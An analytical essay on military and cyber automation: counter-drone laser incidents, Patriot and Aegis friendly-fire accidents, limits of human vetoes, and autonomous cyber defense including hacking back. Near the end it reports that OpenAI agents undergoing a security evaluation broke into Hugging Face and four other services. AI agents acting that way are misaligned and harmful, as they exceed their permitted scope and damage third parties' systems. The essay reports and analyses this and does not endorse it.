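In February 2026, US personnel made two mistakes with a counter-drone laser in Texas. In the first, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser on loan from the Pentagon at an object near Fort Bliss, an Army base in El Paso. Late on February 10, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, closed the airspace over the city. It announced a ten-day closure but lifted it within eight hours. Airlines canceled 14 flights, and medical evacuation flights had to reroute.

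The government first blamed a Mexican cartel's drone, but the laser's target was probably a party balloon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) says the object turned out to be Mylar balloons. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) also called it a balloon. However, the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the laser did not hit a target.

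It isn't publicly clear who approved the shot. The FAA had not accepted that the weapon was safe around aircraft, and one of its lawyers had reportedly warned for days that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez was still trying to make the Pentagon report on what had happened (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

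On February 25, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso, shot down a small drone with the same type of laser. The drone belonged to CBP, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. In a joint statement quoted in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026), the agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said no commercial aircraft were nearby. The FAA extended a flight ban in the area until June 24. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents (Reuters, 2026).

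The two errors were different. At El Paso the operators apparently mistook a balloon for a drone, which a better camera might have prevented. At Fort Hancock the soldiers correctly identified a drone but were wrong about whose it was. A message from CBP would have prevented that mistake, which a better camera would not reliably fix. People rather than software decided to fire in both cases, so human approval is a weak safeguard if the human lacks the relevant information.

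Nobody was aboard either target, and nobody appears to have been hurt. This supports looser rules if we consider only the targets, since mistakes about uncrewed machines do less harm than mistakes about people. But the FAA closed the airspace because it was worried that passenger planes might be in the beam's path, whatever the operators were aiming at.

After these incidents, the agencies tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March. According to DefenseScoop, they fired it for several seconds at the body of a retired Boeing 767, at the laser's maximum effective range, and defense officials reported no damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the weapon would block its operator from firing. At one point the laser shut itself off unexpectedly because it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque. The FAA (2026) concluded in April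 that the system does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

This automation overrides a person to hold fire, so its mistakes will usually result in a missed drone rather than harm to an airliner. That makes it easier to accept than software that decides to shoot. However, the shut-off seems to depend at least partly on signals from aircraft. A balloon sends none, and small drones or old light aircraft may not either. The test on the 767 is also less reassuring for a plane close to the laser, where the beam is presumably stronger.

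### Debris and jamming

Hitting the right drone can also hurt bystanders. A Shahed carries tens of kilograms of explosive, which may still go off when the drone falls on a street. A heavy machine-gun bullet that misses can come down more than 6 km away. In a war, defenders often accept these risks because the drone would otherwise reach its target. Over an American suburb, where most suspicious drones are harmless, shooting at a drone may well be more dangerous than leaving it alone. Altman and Newdick note that in late 2024 the US military command responsible for the homeland was not yet considering lasers or guns for use against drones there, mainly because of these risks.

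Jamming is harder to confine to one target, though it seems gentler. It can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, according to *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer strong enough to confuse a drone may also affect receivers well beyond it. Many consumer drones share radio bands with Wi-Fi, and some fly over the mobile phone network. Blocking that network can cut off phone calls, including those to an ambulance.

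The directive exempts jammers based on their target and the kind of force they use, regardless of location. Near a runway, though, the other systems using the same frequencies matter more than the target.

### Who can stop a counter-drone weapon in the United States?

The US military may act against drones that threaten its bases and missions at home, but it has no general authority to police the sky, as a lawyer for the drone industry told Altman and Newdick. It must also notify the FAA of any counter-drone action in US airspace, though how much say this gives the FAA is disputed. On the day of the Fort Hancock closure, a Pentagon nominee told senators that the law requires coordination with the FAA but not its approval.

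On November 9, 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone technology. The FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems and assess their risks, then share any data that show unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce them. If the FAA still isn't satisfied, it can take its own protective measures, including restricting airspace. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) describes the process as building on earlier cooperation, including the laser assessment.

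The agencies haven't published the text, and an FAA official told reporters that anyone who wants it must file a freedom-of-information request. The announcement doesn't mention a power to veto a weapon. If the FAA has none, its strongest option is still to protect passengers by grounding flights, as it did at El Paso. Doing the assessments earlier should at least make sudden closures rarer, although Hegseth's push for faster counter-drone approvals may pressure the assessors.

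The agencies also plan a shared list of approved technologies. This would help with questions about hardware, such as whether a laser can damage an airliner. The list alone would not have saved the drone at Fort Hancock, where one agency had not sent another a flight notice. The list may also need to specify where each system is allowed. The task force's spokesman told Vincent there is "no one-size-fits-all solution" and that protecting a barracks may take very different equipment from protecting a runway.

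## What does the record of missile defense show about human supervision?

Armed forces have used automatic missile defenses for more than forty years, and some of the worst mistakes led to official inquiries. This record is probably the best evidence on whether an operator who can stop a weapon really controls it. In 2003, operators of the US Army's Patriot system could have prevented two shots that killed friendly aircrew. In one case they trusted a wrong classification, and in the other an officer gave an order without realizing that it would make the system fire. But people have also made terrible mistakes when the computer's data were correct, so requiring a person to approve each shot isn't a reliable remedy either.

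### What an operator can stop

The Phalanx gun is the simplest of the three main US systems. One radar searches for approaching objects, and another tracks the target and the gun's bullets so that the computer can keep correcting its aim. In automatic mode, the computer selects targets mainly by their speed and course. The operator can hold fire or switch the gun off, but may have only seconds to do so because the gun's range is so short.

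Aegis, also a warship system, combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and missiles, classify them and match them to the ship's interceptors. Officers follow the tracks on screens in the combat information center. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Aegis can automate the whole sequence from tracking to firing. But in both Aegis accidents described below, people decided to fire.

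Patriot defends bases and troops on land. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience working on Army air defense, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it operator-supervised. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

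Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence what the computer engages. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it has to tell missiles from aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for people to run step by step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

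### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado began descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor killed both members of the Tornado's crew.

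The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributory factors. The battery's computer used criteria for anti-radiation missiles that covered types from all over the world, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery didn't have the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and knew little about what else was flying.

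The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US inquiry concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible because the British board counted those rules among the causes.

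The crew had a minute, which is a long time in missile defense, but they had little information with which to challenge the computer. They checked for a friendly reply, but the computer had also used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so the same broken transponder misled both the software and the crew. The crew thought they were defending themselves against a missile, and a rule that let Patriot engage only missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had classified it as one.

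### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

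*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation attributed the accident to operators, including those at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command, which ran the war, eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

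This case is more troubling for human supervision than the Tornado case, because commanders had put the launchers on standby to give people more control. An officer who didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode, or forgot it under pressure, caused a launch by taking the launchers off standby. In principle, operators could still have stopped the interceptor in flight, but only if they had realized within moments that the missile on their screens didn't exist.

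The Air Force then took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, and the units launched no more interceptors in that war. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask a higher headquarters about a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". By luck, no more ballistic missiles came. The rule protected friendly aircraft but gave up much of the defense.

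### Why a veto may not be control

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley names this unwarranted trust as a major contributor to both accidents, and says the crews did what their Army training and commanders had encouraged.

Trusting the system would have been reasonable in some situations. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the real ones. At that rate, even if operators had seen the system classify aircraft correctly thousands of times, a reported missile would have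 had only about an even chance of being real.

Operators also have to stay alert when almost nothing happens. The general who asked for Hawley's study of the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley writes that people are poor at this kind of monitoring. When something unusual happens, they take longer to notice it and resume control than people who have been running the system by hand.

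Operators may also lose skill. An operator who mostly watches gets less practice at the judgments needed in an emergency, and simulators can't easily reproduce emergencies that nobody has foreseen. The Army also reduced Patriot crews' training and experience after 1991. Training emphasized routine drills, and operators often moved to other jobs before they became experts. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew has.

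A veto improves safety only if the operator sometimes has information the computer lacks, understands what the computer is about to do, and has time to intervene. The crew that shot down the Tornado had some time but no useful second source of information. The officer in the F/A-18 case misunderstood what his order would do. Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term and officials could consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

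The record of missile defense is a problem for machine-target exceptions that rely on supervision. Two of Directive 3000.09's exemptions from senior review apply only to operator-supervised systems. Patriot's automatic mode gives operators the controls to supervise it, but how well they can use those controls depends partly on problems that arise after officials approve the weapon, such as crew turnover, a missing radio or a transponder fault.

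The Army added oversight to the decision to engage and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He also thinks operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo and let missiles through, so he doesn't conclude that armies should give up automatic modes. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, while Hawley puts more weight on expert crews who learn from experience when to trust the system. His view seems to fit the evidence better, since giving an unprepared crew more control may change very little.

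### When people decided

The deadliest accident involving Aegis resulted from a human decision. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, looking into reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The aircraft was climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported it as descending toward the ship. They made this mistake even though they had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, roughly four times as long as the Patriot crew had with the Tornado.

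However, it would be unfair to blame only the people in the room. *Machine Failing* reports that Aegis didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator. Another possible cause is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. Anyone asking about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. The study acknowledges other possible explanations, such as operators confusing range with altitude.

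Automation might have prevented the disaster, for example by blocking or flagging a shot at a climbing aircraft. But whether Aegis in a fully automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on the rules people had programmed, and the Tornado's crew died because such rules were too broad.

A more recent Aegis accident involved bad data and bad judgment. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea during Houthi attacks from Yemen. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile exploded, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The ship's screens had shown the jets as "unknown", and the ship's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

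The friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly for weeks, but TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. So this was partly a case of automation bias, even though people decided to fire. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew didn't properly understand the plan for the aircraft's return. Investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

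The crew also missed a chance to stop the attack. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing flaws in Aegis, including a friend-or-foe problem that also affected other ships.

| Accident | What the system showed | What people did | Deaths |
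|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Accurate altitudes for a climbing aircraft | Reported a descent and fired | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Accepted the classification and fired | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | Made launchers ready, unaware they would fire | 1 |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Unknown aircraft | Took them for cruise missiles and fired | 0 |

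All four accidents destroyed crewed aircraft. In three of them, people or software misidentified the aircraft as a missile, the easiest kind of machine target to justify attacking automatically. Attacking a missile is morally different from attacking a person, but that difference doesn't protect people whose aircraft looks like a missile on a screen.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On March 2, 2026, early in the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

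"Air defenses" can include fighter aircraft as well as ground systems such as Patriot batteries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a similar report from The Wall Street Journal. If this is right, a pilot presumably fired the missiles, and the case provides little evidence about automatic ground defenses.

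Officials don't appear to have published a finding on what fired or whether automation played a part. CENTCOM declined to comment on the F/A-18 because an investigation was under way. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes events from September, still gives no cause for the losses beyond friendly fire. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the incident as a warning about AI, but the public evidence doesn't yet support that reading.

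On December 4, a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, and the F-16's pilot ejected. Two days later, the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Neither term indicates whether a person or a computer made the mistake.

### Two errors out of what?

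In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, according to the Defense Science Board. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, and the board called the defense a "substantial success".

Patriot also fired at two friendly aircraft, but the error rate depends on what we divide by. Two out of 11 engagements is 18%. Two out of 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would put the rate at around one in a million. The 18% figure is useful for judging how far to trust a decision to fire, while the figure per sortie is a better measure of the danger to a pilot. *Machine Failing* gets 25% by counting three friendly-fire incidents among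 12 engagements, but in the third, the pilot of an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft.

The number of successes also has to be judged against how difficult the targets were. Victoria Samson, an analyst quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), noted that Patriot had faced Iraqi missiles slower than the Scuds that gave it trouble in 1991, and had been unable to handle low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly disagreed about the difficulty, because the missiles' short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude made the crews' task harder.

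A tally of wrongly attacked aircraft also leaves out failures to fire. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The computer's timing had drifted during long continuous operation, which made its tracking inaccurate. Engineers knew about the problem and had written a fix, but hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. An operator's power to veto a launch would not have helped, because the battery didn't fire.

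Near misses are harder to count than accidents. Hawley mentions anecdotes about Patriot nearly hitting friendly aircraft in 1991. When an operator correctly rejects a false track, there is no accident and there may be no public inquiry. Accident reports therefore overrepresent failures of supervision, and they can't show how many mistakes it prevented. They also can't show whether people or automatic modes are safer overall, because the crews, targets and amount of friendly traffic differed from case to case.

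Even a complete count of the friendly aircraft shot at would miss some of the harm, such as damage on the ground. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor was passing over a neighborhood in Bahrain on March 9, 2026, when an explosion badly damaged homes. If the interceptor was chasing a real drone, the battery may have identified its target correctly.

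## Does the exception make sense for autonomous cyber defense?

Every target in cyber defense is a machine, so a "machines only" exception would exclude nothing. It would cover both software that disconnects an infected laptop from its owner's network and software that wipes a stranger's server in another country. The Pentagon's directive doesn't separate the two either, because it leaves out cyberspace capabilities. A more useful rule would depend on whose machine the software affects.

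### From blocking traffic to disabling the attacker

Autonomous cyber defense can respond to an intrusion in at least six ways.

| Response | What the software does | Whose machine it changes | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Refuses connections that look hostile | The defender's | Customers or staff can't connect |
| Isolate a computer | Cuts it off from the rest of the network | The defender's | Work that relies on it stops |
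| Patch a computer | Installs a corrected version of a flawed program | The defender's | The new version crashes |
| Deceive the intruder | Plants fake files, passwords or servers and watches who touches them | The defender's | Staff chase a false alarm |
| Act on a machine in someone else's network | Enters a computer the attacker is using, for example to delete a malicious program | A third party's, often another victim's | The owner loses data or service |
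| Disable the attacker's systems | Wipes or overloads the attacker's computers | The attacker's, if the defender has found the right ones | A bystander suffers, or a state retaliates |

The responses further down the table are more aggressive but not necessarily more harmful. Isolating the server that holds a hospital's records could hurt more people than deleting one malicious file from a rented server abroad.

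### Why it matters who owns the machine

The most important distinction is between the defender's own network and everyone else's. A company can accept risks to its own computers, and it knows or can find out what each one does and which ones must stay on. Outside its network, it usually has neither permission nor this knowledge.

Ownership also affects who pays for mistakes. Suppose that isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, while leaving an intruder on it costs $10,000. Isolation makes sense whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 1%, so the software can act on weak evidence. If the machine holds a hospital's records, and a false alarm would do as much harm as a missed intruder, the chance must be above 50%, and a person should probably check first.

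These figures are invented, but a hospital's managers could estimate the real ones, and they are responsible for both kinds of error. If the software attacks a stranger's server, the stranger suffers the harm. The defender doesn't know how large that harm is and may treat it as zero, and then almost any suspicion would seem to justify an attack.

Gillibrand's bill draws roughly this line by requiring senior approval for AI in cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's systems. The rule covers "reasonably likely" effects as well as intended ones, so it includes software that affects outside systems by accident. It also counts systems the Pentagon controls but doesn't own as the Pentagon's, which should include military networks that contractors run.

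The bill's clause on defending the department's own networks is less precise. It covers operations "undertaken to protect" them, which limits an operation's purpose but not where it takes place. An official could say that breaking into an attacker's server protects the network. The gap is fairly small, because the operation would still need senior approval for its outside effects. But officials approve an application before its first deployment, not each time it acts, so an automatic retaliation program could presumably retaliate many times without further approval.

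Some defenses are hard to classify as internal or external. A decoy document that reports its location when a thief opens it runs on the thief's computer, though it does very little there. An internet provider that blocks traffic changes only its own equipment, but it can cut off thousands of people. The bill handles the second case better than a rule based on who owns the equipment would, because it focuses on outside effects.

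### A worm that repaired computers

In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix about a month earlier. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, tried to remove Blaster and install the fix, and then searched for more computers to enter.

Welchia was supposed to help, but its traffic overwhelmed networks. It nearly halted web services for 50,000 PCs on the Navy's internal network, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). A Navy captain quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", which floods a system with traffic until it stops working. The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped well with Blaster, but its network couldn't handle Welchia either. The computer scientist Nicholas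 Weaver (2003) wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Patching is one of the milder responses in the table, but it did harm here because Welchia's author used it on other people's computers without permission and without knowing how much traffic their networks could carry.

Those computers were exposed because the Navy was still testing Microsoft's fix, which it had been about to install. It was being cautious because earlier patches had caused problems. The captain told Route Fifty that caution usually "rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you". Several federal officials concluded that agencies needed to patch faster and more automatically. Welchia is therefore a good argument for automation inside a network, even though it also counts against automation outside it.

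### 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes

Automation can be unsafe even when it stays within its permitted limits. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to help Falcon, its intrusion detection software, collect data on new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike (2024), the update contained a defect that the company's checks missed, and it crashed Windows computers that were online during the next 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

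That small share included computers at hospitals, banks and airlines, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned US hospital networks from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services with a measured recovery time were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The network scans can't show how many hospitals had workarounds or whether any patients were harmed.

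Every customer had chosen to run Falcon, and the update wasn't a response to an intrusion. But an autonomous defense could fail in the same way if it sent one bad rule to every computer it protected. Repairs were slow because technicians needed direct access to each crashed machine. Having people approve the update separately for each of 8.5 million computers would not have been practical, and a person approving it once for all of them might have missed the defect too.

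After an update crashed 8.5 million computers, CrowdStrike promised to send future updates to a small group first, and to let customers choose when and where to install them. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines, and somebody had noticed the crashes before the update went to the rest, about 85,000 computers would have failed. But a staged release leaves the other 99% without the new protection for longer, so how much delay is acceptable depends on how fast attackers move.

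### How fast do intruders move?

Estimates of how soon attackers use a newly published flaw differ widely. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median time from disclosure to attack fell from 771 days for flaws published in 2018 to zero for those published in 2025 and 2026. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found no noticeable change from 2022 to 2026, with a median between 2 and 5 days in every year.

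The two measures count different flaws. *SoK* includes only those that entered a catalog of exploited flaws within 90 days of publication, so it leaves out any that attackers first used years later. The Zero Day Clock seems to include these, which makes exploitation look slower in older years. A flaw published in January 2025 could not show a delay of 771 days in data from July 2026, because only about 540 days had passed. At least some of the fall to zero is probably an artifact. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) avoids this problem by following every flaw for the same length of time. *Certifying Ghosts* says its data don't prove AI caused the change.

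Even by the less alarming figures, attackers need only days to exploit a flaw, so a fix installed a month later would often come too late. Between 24% and 30% of the flaws in *SoK*'s sample were already in the catalog by the day of publication, so quick patching could not have prevented those attacks. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that the people it consulted expect attackers to have working exploits before fixes come out. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon data in which 22% of breaches involved credential abuse and 20% involved exploited flaws.

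Independent figures on how fast intruders move inside a network are harder to find. TechTarget reports an estimate by ReliaQuest, a security company, that intruders in 2025 took 34 minutes on average to spread to other systems. Stealing data took as little as six minutes, down from four hours in 2024. ReliaQuest sells faster defenses, so it has an interest in showing that attacks are fast. But if its figures are even roughly right, an analyst who has to wake up, log in and approve isolating each machine will often be too late.

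Speed is therefore a good reason to automate blocking and isolation, as it is for shooting down missiles, but a much weaker reason to automate attacks on outside machines. Once the software has cut off the infected computers, the intruder can't take anything more from them, and an investigator can spend hours or days deciding whether to enter the server behind the attack.

A flood of traffic is a harder case, because it can overwhelm the defender's connection before it reaches the defender's filters. But these floods often come from thousands of hijacked home computers and cameras, and striking back at all of them would mostly hurt their owners. The defender's internet provider can usually help more by filtering the traffic before it reaches the defender's connection.

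### What defensive software could do by 2026

The best public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in 2025. Organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code, and the teams' systems had to find and fix them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. Finding and patching a flaw took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

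Published success rates for the same contest differ because the sources use different totals. CyberScoop reports that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, both shares of all 70. DARPA's written results give 86% and 68%, which match the count in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, where the total is the contest's 63 challenges. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

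They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of those in C, a language common in operating systems and other basic software. A patch that passes a contest's tests may also still fail on a hospital's computers.

AI models now find flaws in widely used software, but the evidence that this has sped up repairs is mixed. According to *SoK*, Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 50 days in 2020 to 2023. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days. Across the wider industry, the yearly median repair time has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016, based on a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to vendors. The initiative gives vendors 120 days, so many of them may be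 working to that deadline.

Other researchers train software to respond to an intrusion in progress. The CAGE challenges are a series of competitions that defense researchers from the United States and allied countries started in 2021. In them, a defensive agent protects a simulated network from a simulated intruder. The agent can inspect a computer, remove malicious software, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. It loses points when the intruder controls a machine, but also when it restores one, because restoring interrupts service for users. Over many rounds, the agent learns a strategy that keeps its losses low.

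The scoring has the same role as the dollar figures in the laptop example, and somebody has to choose the numbers. If an agent has learned that every server is worth the same, it may switch off the one a hospital can't do without. This is a reason to give the agent a list of machines it may not isolate without asking. Only the network's owner can write that list.

### Attacks pass through innocent machines

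Attribution means working out who is behind an attack. Intruders rarely connect to the victim directly. They typically break into one computer, use it to break into a second, perhaps in another country, and attack from there. The victim sees only the last machine in the chain. To trace the attack back, investigators need records from each machine's owner, who may not have kept them or may refuse to share them.

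In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. Statewatch quotes the article as saying that MonsterMind would detect an attack and automatically "block it from entering the country". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, it could also have fired back without any human involvement. Snowden worried that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

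The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, so it is unclear whether anyone built the retaliation feature. But Snowden's objection applies to any system that retaliates automatically. Attackers could even exploit such a system by routing an attack through a machine they wanted the United States to damage.

Blocking at a national scale also raises a privacy concern. Snowden said the NSA would first need secret access to virtually all private communications entering the country from abroad. A company filtering its own traffic doesn't need that access.

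A case from July 2026 shows how long attribution can take even when nobody is trying to frame anyone. OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't know this until after the disclosure.

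The agents had also broken into accounts at four publicly available services and had operated from a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. If Hugging Face had run software that automatically struck back at the source, it might well have hit that customer, another victim. Containing the intrusion did not require knowing who was behind it.

When Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to analyze records of the attack, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to a Chinese open-weight model that they could run themselves. This is a fair argument for AI companies to loosen their terms for defenders who study attacks on their own systems. But models can't easily distinguish a victim's requests from an intruder's. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted users access to models with fewer restrictions.

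### For and against hacking back

"Hacking back" means entering or disabling a machine outside one's own network in response to an attack. Supporters point out that blocking an attack leaves the attacker free to try again or choose another victim. Communications of the ACM notes that attackers can use compromised computers to attack targets in other countries. Removing a malicious program from one of those computers could protect the computer's owner and many other people.

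Supporters also have a partial answer to the attribution problem. To stop an attack, a defender only has to know which machine it is coming from. Identifying the person or government responsible matters for punishment. This argument works reasonably well for a limited action, such as deleting a malicious program, on a machine that investigators have examined. It doesn't justify wiping the whole machine, which may also run a clinic's appointment system.

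Limited actions can go wrong too. Snowden said that in 2012 NSA hackers tried to get into a major internet router in Syria and accidentally disabled it, severely disrupting the country's internet access for a time. The benefit may also be short-lived, since an attacker who loses one server can often rent or hijack another. Hacking back can also destroy evidence that the police need. If the machine belongs to a foreign government, its automated defenses might respond.

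The case for letting a government do this carefully seems fairly strong, at least against a server that attackers are using repeatedly. A private company has a weaker case, because it usually knows less about the machine and has less reason to care about the machine's owner. The case for automating it is weaker still, because acting within minutes is rarely necessary.

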